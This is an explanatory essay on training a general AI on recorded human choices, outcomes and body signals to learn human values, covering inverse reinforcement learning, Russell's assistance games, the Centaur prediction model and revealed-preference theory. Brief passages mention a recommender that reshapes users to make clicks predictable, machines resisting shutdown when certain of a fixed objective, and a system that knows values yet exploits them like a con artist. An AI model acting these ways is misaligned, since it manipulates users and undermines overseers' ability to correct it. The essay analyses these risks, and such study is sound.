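# Training a general AI on the record of human behaviour and physiology, and what that record reveals about values

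## The proposal and the argument behind it

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act on what people want, or on what is good for them. One proposal is to train a general AI system, meaning one that can handle many kinds of task, on records of people's choices and their consequences. Computers store a growing share of both, sometimes with measurements of the chooser's body or brain. The system could learn from these records what people value, and act on what it has learnt.

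"The record" means this stored data, which covers human decisions, their circumstances and outcomes, and the accompanying bodily and neural measurements. A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. Values are what matters to a person or for a person, and they can differ from preferences. For example, someone trying to quit smoking may still prefer to have a cigarette late at night.

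### What the record contains

AI developers have used text more than any other part of the record. Diaries, novels, court judgments and forum arguments describe people's decisions and how others reacted. Shops and websites log purchases and clicks, often with the price and the alternatives on offer. Phones and ticket gates log journeys, which show how much time people will give up to get somewhere. Unlike most of the record, clinical files contain both a decision, such as whether to operate, and what happened to the patient afterwards. Game records contain every move, made under rules that everyone knows. Watches and rings log heart rate, sleep and steps. Brain scans cover far fewer people, most of them lying still and doing a laboratory task. Some proposals would have volunteers log their whole lives to provide training data.

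Researchers have also collected choices deliberately. *All raw data for CPC18*, the data behind a 2018 competition in predicting choices, contains 694,500 decisions, each between two gambles with up to ten possible outcomes and with real consequences for the person choosing. Cleaner data would be hard to find, but they cover only choices between gambles. They are useful for studying how people weigh a small chance of a large prize, but not how they weigh a career against a sick parent. The rest of the record has other gaps. A shop's log records little after the purchase, and a watch records the pulse but not the reason for it.

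### Copying, inferring and rewarding

A system can train on the record by copying what people did, inferring what they were trying to achieve, or maximising an outcome or a bodily signal.

Suppose a woman walks to work on dry mornings and takes the bus on wet ones. That rule is her policy. A policy specifies which action an agent (anything that perceives and acts, such as a person or a program) takes in each situation, or the probability of each action. A reward function assigns a number to each situation and action. Hers might give 3 to walking in the dry, −4 to walking in the wet, and 1 to taking the bus in any weather. If she takes the action with the higher number each morning, she follows her policy. Ordinary reinforcement learning also goes from reward function to policy. Designers supply the reward function, and a program uses trial and error to find a policy that earns a high total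 reward over time.

Imitation learning trains a system to do what the recorded people did. A travel planner trained on two years of one woman's morning trips learns to suggest the canal route when it is dry and the bus when it rains, but the training doesn't address why she makes those choices.

Inverse reinforcement learning works back from observed behaviour to a reward function that would explain it. A program might infer from the same two years that she likes walking and dislikes getting wet. If the city then builds a covered arcade along the canal, a planner that copies her behaviour will go on suggesting the bus on wet mornings, because it has only seen her take the bus in the rain, while a planner that maximises the inferred reward function will suggest the arcade. But the inference may be wrong. She may be indifferent to walking, and avoid the bus on dry days because it fills up with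 tourists. That explanation fits her two years of mornings equally well, and if it is true, the arcade is of no use to her.

The remaining approach gives her choices much less weight. The planner takes readings from her watch, counts a low resting heart rate and a high number of steps as reward, and searches for actions that produce them, so it may well send her on foot by a longer route, even in the rain.

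The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton make the best-known recent case for rewards of this sort in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They call them "grounded" because these rewards come from the consequences of an action, not from a person's opinion of it beforehand. A health assistant might use resting heart rate, sleep duration and activity, and a language tutor might use exam results. Silver and Sutton object that human raters approve or reject advice before anyone has tried it, so a system that learns from raters cannot discover strategies they underestimate. They make a similar objection to copying people. They suggest that a system trained on human thought and expert answers from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by the spirits in things, and would have needed contact with the world to learn otherwise.

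People's preferences still guide the reward in this scheme, although it is built from measured signals. The user states a goal such as getting fitter, a neural network selects and combines signals into a reward that fits the goal, and the user's reported satisfaction later corrects the combination. A report after the event also counts as grounded, as when someone who has eaten a cake says whether it was tasty.

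But Silver and Sutton are writing about agents that act and gather their own experience, which they expect to dwarf human data, so their argument only partly supports training on a stored record. Such a record contains only the outcomes of what people happened to do. For example, the commuter's watch has no readings from walks in the rain because she never took one.

### Where the idea came from

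Inferring what people are after has the clearest history of the three. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They wanted to teach machines skills from demonstrations and to find out what natural systems are maximising. Two of their three algorithms require the whole policy as input, while the third needs only a finite set of observed sequences of behaviour, which is all that a record provides. In every case they met the commuter's problem on a larger scale, because many different reward functions made the observed policy optimal. As a rule of thumb, they favoured the reward function that most separates the observed policy from inferior ones.

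This ambiguity matters little for copying a skill. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gave an algorithm that performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's own unknown reward function, even though it may never recover that function. A machine can therefore learn to drive like a good driver without identifying what the driver values, which makes the method much less useful for learning those values than for copying the driving.

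Stuart Russell, the second author of the 2000 paper, later made the idea a principle for AI as a whole in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He restates the book's three principles in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. A machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences as fully as it can; it should start out uncertain what those preferences are; and what it learns about them should ultimately come from human behaviour. Preferences here cover everything a person might care about, however far in the future, and behaviour includes any choice between options. Russell is arguing against what he calls the standard model of AI, in which designers write down an objective and the machine pursues it. He thinks designers will hardly ever write the objective down completely and correctly. He gives the example of software that selects social media content to maximise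 clicks, which can learn to change its users into people whose clicks are easier to predict.

Russell's third principle should be read as calling for continued learning from people, not only training on stored data. If a machine is unsure which of two objectives is right and no further evidence can ever arrive, it may as well maximise the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, and it then behaves exactly like a machine with one fixed objective. Uncertainty makes a difference only while people can still supply evidence. Russell therefore works with assistance games, in which a human knows the payoff and a robot has to maximise it without knowing it. The human may act partly to teach the robot. For example, the commuter might walk in light drizzle one morning to teach her planner about her preferences. In these games an uncertain robot has no incentive to stop people from switching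 it off, and may have a positive incentive to let them. A system that learnt everything from the record and then stopped learning would seem to lose that protection.

Others thought that machine ethics lacked a dataset. In June 2018 the non-profit EthicsNet (2018) announced the Guardians' Challenge, a competition for ideas on how to build a collection of examples of good conduct from which machines could learn. The prizes came to at most $10,000. Watson, in *How would you teach AI to be kind?*, took as the model ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures that had helped drive progress in machine vision, and argued that without data all discussion of machine ethics would stay academic. The immediate aim was only to build machines that behave about as well as a well-brought-up small child or a friendly dog.

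Gordon Worley doubted the plan in his first-place entry, *A developmentally situated approach*. He argued that people and animals learn how to behave by acting in situations they are part of and getting feedback suited to their stage of development. For example, a parent tells a small child never to hit anyone and leaves the exceptions for later. A conventional dataset offers nothing like this, so Worley expected it to fall short. He proposed instead that people correct AI assistants during ordinary use. He acknowledged that learning would go at human speed and depend on partnerships with the companies that make the assistants, and that people from different cultures would give conflicting corrections.

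The argument relies heavily on Worley's stated assumption that AI is no exception to how humans and animals learn norms. That now looks doubtful for knowledge of norms, because language models have learnt from text to predict many common moral judgements. The assumption is more convincing when applied to motivation. Worley assumes a learner that already wants to find out and follow the norms around it, and his proposal does not cover how to build that motive, though a dataset does not obviously supply it either.

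Two years later the practical question was still open. Armstrong (2020) was starting work on deducing human preferences, and in *Databases of human behaviour and preferences?* he asked readers of the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, for suitable data. He wanted more than a thousand real people making non-trivial decisions in fairly simple circumstances. Commenters suggested auction bids, elections, poker, online dating, advertisement clicks, chess, and the labels in ImageNet, since a person had chosen each label from a thousand options. Worley pointed to the EthicsNet entries but cautioned that he had won by doubting the approach.

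In a reply to Armstrong, Charlie Steiner said he found games with a score rather dull for this purpose. He preferred games of taste, such as building a house in *The Sims*, where players show more of what they like, but he noted that open-ended games allow so many actions that they are hard to analyse. This seems to be a general trade-off, since the settings simple enough for clean inference are mostly ones where little is at stake beyond winning or money.

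### Ambitious value learning

The strongest form of the proposal is called ambitious value learning. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* defines it as learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour for an AI system to maximise. A utility function here assigns a number to whole courses of events, and the learned one is meant to capture everything that humans care about. A system with the right utility function and greater ability than humans could do better for people than they would have done for themselves, whereas a system that copies humans can at best match their performance.

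Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* places this aim at the ambitious end of a spectrum. An ambitious learner could keep pursuing a person's goals after their death or, if humanity disappeared, rebuild the kind of civilisation people would want. A narrow learner works out only a person's current subgoals, such as arranging an appointment. An ambitious system might conclude that the commuter should never have taken her job, whereas a narrow one would just get her to the office.

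*What is ambitious value learning?* tests whether the ambitious aim makes sense even in principle by assuming unlimited computing power and unlimited data, including the ability to put a person into any simulated environment, with false memories, and watch what happens. Any actual record contains far less, so an obstacle that remains under these assumptions is also an obstacle to learning from the record. The discussion beneath the essay identifies at least two such obstacles.

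The first obstacle is that a system meant to do better than people must know which of their actions were mistakes. One participant suggests relying on what people say about how they want their lives to go. The essay's author replies that this assumes people make no mistakes when they talk about their lives, which could be false. The other obstacle is that different experiences, or even the same arguments in a different order, might leave a person with different values, in which case there may be no single function to find. The author thinks the ambitious aim is difficult and probably the wrong one to pursue.

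### The premises

The idea keeps coming back mainly because the alternative, programming human values in explicitly, looks worse. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, gives the usual reason, which is that human values seem too complex for anyone to program in, so the best hope may be a system that learns them. The material to learn from already exists. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Russell on the "abundant written and filmed information about humans doing things", from which he expects engineers to be able to model human preferences long before superintelligent systems exist.

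A commenter on *What is ambitious value learning?* doubts that learning from data avoids the difficulty of specifying values. Even if an AI is given a short instruction to learn from the data instead of an impossibly long list of values, someone still has to specify how to infer a goal from an action or a brain, and that specification can be wrong just as the list can. Whether the commenter is right depends on how much an AI can learn from the data without being told how to interpret it. The argument for the proposal needs most or all of the following.

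1. **The record suffices to predict people.** With enough of it, a system can forecast what someone will do, including in situations that differ somewhat from the recorded ones.
2. **Choices reveal preferences.** When a person takes one option and leaves another, the choice is evidence of how that person ranks them. Economists speak of a revealed preference when they attribute a preference on this evidence.
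3. **A system can separate mistakes from preferences.** In the passage that *On Controllability of AI* quotes, Russell grants that people are irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed. Usually one of two chess players loses, he observes, but not on purpose.
4. **Bodily signals supply what choices leave out.** A pulse or a brain scan might show how strongly someone feels about an option, or what a person unable to choose would want. In Russell's slides, which the Future of Life Institute (2019) published, emotional states appear both as influences on behaviour and as evidence of preferences. Some researchers go further and would ground values in neuroscience.
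5. **Instruments can measure those signals well enough.** A signal that carries information about value in principle is of little use if random error swamps it.
6. **Outcomes show which decisions were good.** If the patients who had the operation did better than those who waited, operating was the better decision.
7. **The preferences found in this way are the values that a system should serve.** Russell himself does not accept this without exceptions. The same Future of Life Institute slides propose giving zero weight to sadism and envy.

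The three ways of training depend on different premises in this list. Copying needs little more than the premise about prediction, but it repeats people's mistakes along with their good decisions, and it assumes that what people do is good enough to repeat. Inferring a reward function also needs the premises about choices and mistakes, and its ambitious version needs the strongest form of the last premise. Using a recorded outcome or a bodily signal as the reward does not need revealed preference, but it needs the premises about signals, measurement and outcomes, and somebody still has to decide which signal should be the reward.

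## Predicting what people do

The argument's first premise, that the record is enough to predict people, is the easiest to test, because researchers can hold back part of a record, have a system forecast it, and score the forecasts. The broadest tests so far use psychology experiments. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Psych-101, a collection of 10.7 million choices made by just over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Participants chose between slot machines with unknown payouts, took memory tests, learnt to sort objects into categories, and worked out which sequences of choices led to rewards.

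The researchers rewrote each participant's session as text, with the instructions, what the person saw, what they chose and what feedback they got. They then fine-tuned (further trained) Llama 3.1 70B on these transcripts. Llama is a language model from Meta, a program that has learnt from a huge amount of text to predict the next word, and this version has 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The researchers left these unchanged and added a small set of new ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. They trained the new parameters only on the words that recorded a human response, so that the system learnt to predict people and not to complete instructions. Training took about five days on a single graphics processor, and the researchers named the result Centaur.

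### How well Centaur predicts

Binz and his colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. Before each choice, the model assigns a probability to every possible response. The score for that choice is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the response the person made. The overall score is the average over all choices, and lower is better. A forecaster who always gives 50% to each of two options scores 0.69.

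Centaur scored 0.44 on the new participants, against 0.58 for Llama without fine-tuning. The researchers also tested 14 existing cognitive and statistical models, most of them built by psychologists for one kind of task, and these averaged 0.56. These scores mean that Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to what the person did, and the specialist models about 57%. The gain is modest but consistent, since Centaur beat the specialist model in all but one of the experiments compared.

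The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the specialist models, because each used one set of parameters for everybody. Psychologists usually fit such a model to each person separately and then predict that person's later choices, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. Sharing parameters is fair if the aim is to forecast strangers' choices, but the comparison doesn't show that Centaur would beat a specialist model already fitted to an hour of that person's choices.

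The premise also requires some success in situations that differ from the recorded ones. Binz and his colleagues tested their model in three such situations. They changed the story of a Psych-101 task from space travel to magic carpets. They added a third slot machine to a task that had two. Finally, they asked the model questions in logical reasoning, a subject they had excluded from the training data.

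| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialist model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Third slot machine | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Scores can't be compared across rows because the tasks offer different numbers of responses. Centaur did best in every row. The specialist model for the slot machines, with parameters carried over from the two-machine task, did little better than random guessing among three options, which would score 1.10.

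Centaur has since done fairly well on tasks much further from its training data. In *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026) applied it to nine earlier studies in which people read computer code and, for example, said what it would output or how readable it was. Centaur's predictions matched the spread of human answers more closely than Llama's did. Centaur also gained more than Llama from the task description and depended less on the participants' earlier answers, which suggests that it had learnt more than how people tend to fill in questionnaires.

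### What more data and larger models would buy

The remaining errors may be temporary if prediction keeps improving with model size. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen models on Psych-101, ranging from 135 million to 14 billion parameters. Size hardly affected how well the models predicted new people doing familiar experiments. Among the eight models they could compare most cleanly, fine-tuning improved scores by 0.188 on average, while increasing size from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters improved them by only 0.019. With enough added parameters, a 0.6-billion-parameter model matched their own reproduction of Centaur. Adding participants also helped less and less, as successive doublings of the data improved the largest model's score by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008.

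For unfamiliar experiments, Oh and Gobet used eighteen from Psych-201, a successor to Psych-101 that is 3.5 times as large. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduced Psych-201. The same eight models that scored between 0.509 and 0.537 on familiar experiments scored between 0.788 and 1.033 on these, and the larger ones were clearly better. Only three of the fourteen fine-tuned models beat the best model without any fine-tuning, which scored 0.869, whereas all fourteen had beaten it on familiar experiments.

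The models seem to have little room left to improve at predicting the kinds of behaviour they were trained on, but a lot of room on other kinds. For someone training a general system on the record, this suggests collecting more kinds of situation before collecting more people in the same situations. Every subset of Oh and Gobet's data covered all 160 experiments, so they didn't test this directly.

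### Behaviour with or without a mind behind it

Binz and his colleagues presented Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the human mind, and many psychologists objected. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that Centaur leads away from such a theory, towards a model of behaviour that leaves cognition out. A theory of cognition proposes mechanisms that rule out some patterns of behaviour. No serious theory lets memories of events become easier to retrieve as time passes, for instance, but Orr and colleagues think Centaur could learn such a pattern as easily as a real one if someone put it in the training data. And if Centaur had predicted badly, nobody could have said which idea about the mind was wrong. They also complain that Binz's team left out the obvious rivals, models built on cognitive architectures such as ACT-R and Soar, which simulate how parts of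 the mind work together.

Binz's team did have one contrary result. In a game where players had to predict either a person or an artificial agent with matching statistics, Centaur predicted the people with 64% accuracy and the artificial agent with only 35%. This shows that what Centaur learnt is specific to people, but it doesn't answer Orr and colleagues, because their claim concerns what the same training would have produced from other data.

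In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) call it an "ascription fallacy" to infer from human-like output that a machine works as a human does. They tried to show this by matching Centaur without its training. They gave five general language models information about the reward structure of one of Centaur's tasks, sampled their answers many times, and got scores of 0.54 to 0.58 against Centaur's 0.51, where lower is better. They acknowledge that the scores are not directly comparable, since they estimated probabilities by sampling while Binz's team read them directly from the model. When they withheld the reward information for the current trial, two of the models scored 0.67 and 0.69, about as good as tossing a coin. These problems weaken the experiment but not the logical point, because many different mechanisms can produce the same choices.

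A more damaging suspicion was that Centaur might only continue patterns in a person's past choices, without using information about the task. Oh and Gobet tested this in 27 experiments by removing parts of the text and measuring how much of the models' advantage over guessing remained. The models kept 84% of that advantage without the instructions, but they did worse than guessing when vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points" replaced what participants had seen and been told. So the predictions depend on the content of the task, at least on average. Oh and Gobet still regard such models as estimates of how much of people's behaviour is predictable, not as theories of cognition.

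The critics seem to be right that Centaur doesn't explain human behaviour, but the first premise requires only prediction. Even Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, call Psych-101 a valuable resource. The missing mechanism starts to matter when a system has to act in situations the record doesn't cover, because two mechanisms that gave the same predictions on the recorded data may give different ones there.

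### Predicting the next choice and acting alone

In most of these tests, the model sees everything the person has done so far and predicts one more choice, but a system that imitates people has to continue from its own earlier choices. Namazova and colleagues show that a model can do well at the first and fail at the second. In one task, one of two slot machines pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 turns the odds swap. People notice and switch. A rule that repeats the last choice predicts nearly every turn correctly, because people mostly repeat their choices, but when it plays alone it tends to stay with the first machine even after the swap.

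Centaur had a somewhat similar weakness. It predicted choices in this task better than Llama did, although this evidence is less direct because the choices came from a simulated learner, not from people. But when Centaur played by itself, it responded only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never changed machine. In a card-sorting test that wasn't in its training data, where the rule changes without warning, Centaur made many more errors than people do, both by sticking to the old rule and by dropping the right one.

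The two teams disagree about a third task, in which players choose between two slot machines for either one turn or six. Binz and his colleagues let Centaur play it alone and reported that it earned about as much as people did (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored unfamiliar options to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues looked at how often it picked the better machine and found that, unlike people, it did not adjust its choices to the number of turns left. Different ways of playing can earn similar totals, but the claims about exploration are hard to reconcile. Relying on Centaur as a stand-in for people would be unwise until someone resolves this disagreement.

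### Whole lives

Two other systems were trained on records that span years of people's lives, rather than on choices made in a laboratory. Savcisens and colleagues (2024) trained life2vec on Danish national registers, which list dated events such as diagnoses, jobs and changes of address for about six million people. The system treats a life as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats a text as a sequence of words. It predicted early death and some aspects of personality better than earlier methods. Shmatko and colleagues (2025) trained Delphi-2M on the medical histories of 400,000 participants in UK Biobank, a British health study, and then tested it unchanged on 1.9 million Danes. It forecasts the rates of more than a thousand diseases about as accurately as models built for one disease each.

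Gaps in their data limit both systems. People who volunteer for UK Biobank are healthier than the British population, and a register doesn't record the jobs people wanted but didn't apply for. Diagnoses and deaths mostly happen to people, so a system can forecast them very well and still have learnt little about what anyone would choose.

Filming people all day would give a much richer record of their choices. *Lifelogging for Alignment & Immortality* proposes that 1,000 volunteers wear cameras for 14 hours a day over five years, which would produce about 2,900 years of footage. A model trained on this footage would predict a person's next action from all their earlier recordings. The author expects this to capture human thought better than web text, because published text leaves out the drafts, inner dialogue and experience that produced it.

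Collecting the data, without training a model on them, would cost an estimated $1.37 million or so, with $300,000 for cameras and recorders, $770,000 for storage and $300,000 for running the project. The real cost would probably be much higher, because the budget allows only $60 per volunteer per year for running the project and lists no payment to the volunteers, who would be filming every waking hour. A commenter doubts that the footage would be worth it, since most video carries little information and a written description could replace some of it. If volunteers may delete footage to protect their privacy, they will presumably delete some of the moments when they behaved worst, so the training data will show such behaviour less often than it occurs.

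### Is a copy as safe as the people copied?

According to the lifelogging proposal, the copies' values would be no worse than those of the people copied. Ordinary people are imperfect, but few of them would sacrifice everything else to a single goal, as a badly specified machine might. Under the proposal, the copies would also probably have roughly human intelligence, at least at first, which would limit the harm they could do.

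This is probably the best argument for imitation, and it is sound for a perfect copy. For an imperfect copy, its strength depends on where the copy goes wrong. The author concedes that footage constrains a model less than measurements of the brain would, so the model might produce the same behaviour by a different process and then act badly in unfamiliar situations. The author thinks this risk is not too great, because few other processes would fit so much footage. Centaur's results are only partly reassuring. It coped with magic carpets but not with the card-sorting test, and it sometimes got stuck when it acted alone. These failures were harmless, but they were departures from what people do, and where a copy departs from the people copied, their decency no longer limits what it does. A working copy would also meet circumstances that appear nowhere in the footage, such as running as ten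 thousand instances at once.

A second difficulty is that the people copied will differ from one another. Suppose that 950 of the 1,000 volunteers would never take a bribe and 50 always would. A model that accurately reproduces the whole group, imitating a volunteer chosen at random each time, takes 5% of the bribes it is offered. If it is offered twenty, it has a 64% chance of taking at least one, although 95% of the volunteers would take none. The model therefore has to imitate the same suitable person every time.

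Getting a model to keep simulating the same person may be hard. Centaur reproduced the spread of strategies in a population, which is useful for psychology but creates this problem. In their 2026 study, Binz and colleagues also gave models facts about each participant, such as age, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire results, but this barely changed how well the models predicted that participant's responses. Years of footage would contain far more information about a person than a questionnaire does, so the lifelogging proposal might do better. The existing collections can't show whether it would because, as Oh and Gobet note, neither Psych-101 nor Psych-201 tracks individuals across experiments.

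The author would also choose whom to copy, preferring people with the skill and desire to make AI safe. This would help, but somebody would have to judge which people are good enough, and they could not do that from the footage alone. Even the people chosen would not be at their best for the whole five years.

Imitation is least useful for tasks that no human can do, such as curing a currently incurable disease, because the record contains no examples to copy. Copies could still work faster than people and in greater numbers, and the lifelogging proposal would have them work on the safety of more powerful systems, which may be the most sensible use for them. But to make the copies more capable than humans, developers would have to train them further, for instance by rewarding them for results. Each round of that training would create pressure for them to behave differently from the people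 they imitate, and their similarity to those people was supposed to make them safe.

Training on human behaviour may not keep a model's intelligence at the human level. The lifelogging proposal quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who argues that predicting text can be harder than being the person who wrote it, because the text may report events that no human could have foreseen. The same is true of footage if a model has to predict everything the camera records. Training it to predict only the wearer's actions would reduce the problem but would use less of the data.

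### What a perfect forecast leaves out

Suppose all of this worked, and a system could forecast anyone's behaviour as well as possible. For the smoker who is trying to quit, it might give a 70% chance that he smokes again by Friday and a 20% chance that he has given up for good in a year's time. Both forecasts may be exactly right, but we couldn't learn from either that he wants to quit and that smoking again would be a lapse. A health service could use these forecasts to help him quit, and a tobacco company could use the same ones to keep him smoking.

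A perfect predictor would also forecast what a person would say if asked about his values, which adds information. But he may say one thing at breakfast and another at midnight, and the system would forecast both answers equally well, so somebody still has to decide which one counts. More data of the same kind won't remove this difficulty, because even complete knowledge of a person's policy doesn't determine which reward function produced it.

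### Knowing what people value and acting on it

Representing someone's values is also different from being motivated by them. Con artists need to know what their victims care about, and the better they know it, the more dangerous they are. A system trained on the record might likewise learn a lot about what people value and have no tendency to promote it.

*Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) imagines an observer who compares all 160 of Centaur's experiments and concludes that in every one, Centaur read the beginning of a story about somebody in an experiment and continued it. The paper disputes the claim that Centaur is a general model of the mind, but the same description applies to motives. When Centaur predicts that a player will keep the money, the preference for money belongs to the player in the story.

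A language model uses its predictions of the next word to write. A model that can predict kind people will therefore write as a kind person would while the preceding text suggests one, but the same model, with the same knowledge of people, will write as a cheat would if the text suggests a cheat.

Developers usually turn a base model, which has only learnt to predict text, into a useful assistant through further training, called post-training. Binz and colleagues (2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions on Psych-201 and found that post-training almost always made the models worse at predicting people. The average effects were small, between 0.07 and 0.14 standard deviations depending on the kind of training. They were largest in language and reasoning tasks, where the researchers suggest that training for correct answers may overwrite common human mistakes the base model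 had learnt.

These results show that developers can change how a model behaves without making it a better model of people. They don't show whether the assistants have lost their knowledge of people or have only stopped expressing it in their answers, as a teacher who always gives the right answer may still know which wrong one most pupils will choose. The researchers measure similarity to human behaviour, which they distinguish from alignment in the sense of complying with human preferences and values. In practice the two may be diverging. Across four generations of Qwen, a family of open models, the base models became steadily better at predicting people, but the loss of predictive ability from training them to follow instructions grew from 0.02 to 0.16 standard deviations.

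## Inferring preferences from choices

Predicting what the smoker will do doesn't establish what he wants. The argument's second premise, that choices reveal preferences, is supposed to let us infer his wants from his behaviour. Economists have used this premise since the 1930s and have also raised many of the objections to it.

### Revealed preference

Economists used to explain purchases by utility, a quantity of satisfaction that nobody could observe. In "A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour" (1938), Paul Samuelson proposed to build the theory of demand from purchases alone. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals a preference for the first. The theory is testable because it predicts that she will never buy the second basket when she can afford the first. Economists call this consistency condition the weak axiom of revealed preference.

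Suppose apples cost £1 each and pears £2, and a shopper buys two apples and four pears for £10. She could have bought four apples and two pears for £8. The next week the prices swap, and she pays £10 for four apples and two pears, although her earlier basket would now cost only £8. No fixed ranking explains both purchases. A program could run this check on any shop's log that includes prices. But passing it shows only that some ranking fits a shopper's purchases, and usually many do.

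Amartya Sen argued from the 1970s onwards that choices reflect much besides preference. In "Rational Fools" (1977) he described commitment, where people do what they think is right even though they expect another option to leave them better off. A man who visits his mother every Sunday may enjoy the visits or feel he owes them to her, and his phone's location history would look the same either way. Habit also makes preferences hard to infer, since someone who has bought one brand of toothpaste for twenty years may never have ranked it against another.

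People's expectations also make it harder to infer their preferences from their choices, as Sen showed in "Internal Consistency of Choice" (1993). In his example, a man would rather have tea at an acquaintance's house than go home, but he goes home if the acquaintance offers him a choice of tea or cocaine. The two choices look inconsistent, yet he hasn't changed his mind about tea. He goes home because of what he learned about his host from the offer of cocaine.

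Economists can restore consistency by describing the options in more detail, so that tea with a cocaine user is a different option from tea. But if any difference between two situations may count, no choices can be inconsistent, so somebody has to decide which differences matter. A program would also need to know every option the person had, information that is missing from most logs.

Duties seem to be among the things people value, so a system should learn them along with everything else, but it still has to tell duty from pleasure. Suppose a son usually visits his mother on Sundays, and a neighbour starts keeping her company that day. The son may be relieved if he came out of duty, but he will want to keep coming if he enjoyed the visits.

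### From frequencies to strengths of preference

Real people break strict consistency all the time. The commuter from the first section might walk on Monday and take the bus on Tuesday, though both mornings are dry. Most methods therefore assume softmax choice, in which people choose better options more often but not always. Economists and psychologists know it as the Luce-Shepard choice rule, as Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, note. For two options A and B, the probability of choosing A is

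P(A) = exp(β·u(A)) / [exp(β·u(A)) + exp(β·u(B))]

Here u is how much an option is worth to the person, and β is how consistently the person picks the better one. At β = 0 she tosses a coin, and at a very high β she almost never picks the worse option. Dividing P(A) by P(B) and taking logarithms gives

β·(u(A) − u(B)) = ln(P(A) / P(B))

Suppose she walks on 80% of dry mornings and takes the bus on the other 20%. She walks four times as often as she takes the bus, so β·(u(A) − u(B)) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Her choices determine only this product. If walking is worth 2 units more to her than the bus, β is about 0.69. If it is worth only 0.1 more, β is about 13.9. A strong preference that she acts on erratically and a weak one that she acts on reliably both produce the same 80%, so recording more mornings would not distinguish them.

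We can still use the product to compare the strengths of one person's preferences. If she also chooses tea over coffee 95% of the time, the product for tea is ln 19 ≈ 2.94, so her preference for tea is about twice as strong as her preference for walking, provided β is the same in both cases. It may differ, because people take more care over some choices than others. Comparing preferences between people is harder. If a neighbour takes the bus on 80% of dry mornings, we can't tell from the two percentages whether she would mind the city closing the towpath more than the neighbour would mind it cutting the bus. Response times offer some extra evidence on this.

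The meaning of the remaining 20% is also open. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of methods from economics and computer science, shows that the two fields reached the same formula from different assumptions. Economists assume that she chooses the best option every morning but knows things the observer doesn't, such as that her bag is heavy. If these unseen influences follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution, her choices follow the softmax formula exactly. One early machine-learning method treats the 20% as errors, and others derive the formula by assuming that an agent gets a bonus for varying its behaviour. If the 20% are errors, a planner that sends her walking every dry morning would correct them, but if the economists are right, it would overrule her good reasons on one dry morning in five.

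### Chains of decisions

Many choices matter mostly for what they lead to. An annual bus pass costs money today and makes the rest of the year's trips free. To handle such cases, researchers describe a person's situation as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (situations the person can be in), a set of actions, the probability p(s′|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function r(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The long-run worth of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of wherever it leads:

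Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ·Σ p(s′|s,a)·V(s′)

V(s′) is the long-run value of being in state s′, assuming she keeps choosing in the same way. The softmax formula then applies to Q instead of u, so the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β·Q(s,a)).

To infer the reward function, a program starts with a guess, usually a set of weights on features such as minutes of travel or number of road crossings. It uses the guess to compute Q, and from Q the probability of every action in the record. It then adjusts the weights until no change makes the product of these probabilities larger. This is called maximum likelihood estimation. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the predicted total for each feature matches the recorded total at the best fit. So if the current weights imply that the commuter crosses the ring road on five trips out of ten, but she crossed it on three, the program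 lowers the reward for crossing.

Inferring preferences this way takes a lot of computing because the whole planning problem has to be solved again every time the weights change. In the standard exact method, doubling the number of states makes each step take about eight times as much computing. Much of the research surveyed by Rawat and Rust replaces this calculation with neural networks, which approximate Q or V and can handle very large numbers of states.

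Inferring preferences lets researchers predict how people would respond to changes that have never happened. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, so its past offers little guidance on what a lower tax would do, and a model that only copied drivers' current behaviour couldn't predict it. Rawat and Rust describe a study, co-written by Rust, that inferred car buyers' preferences under the high tax and simulated alternatives. It found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher fuel tax could leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

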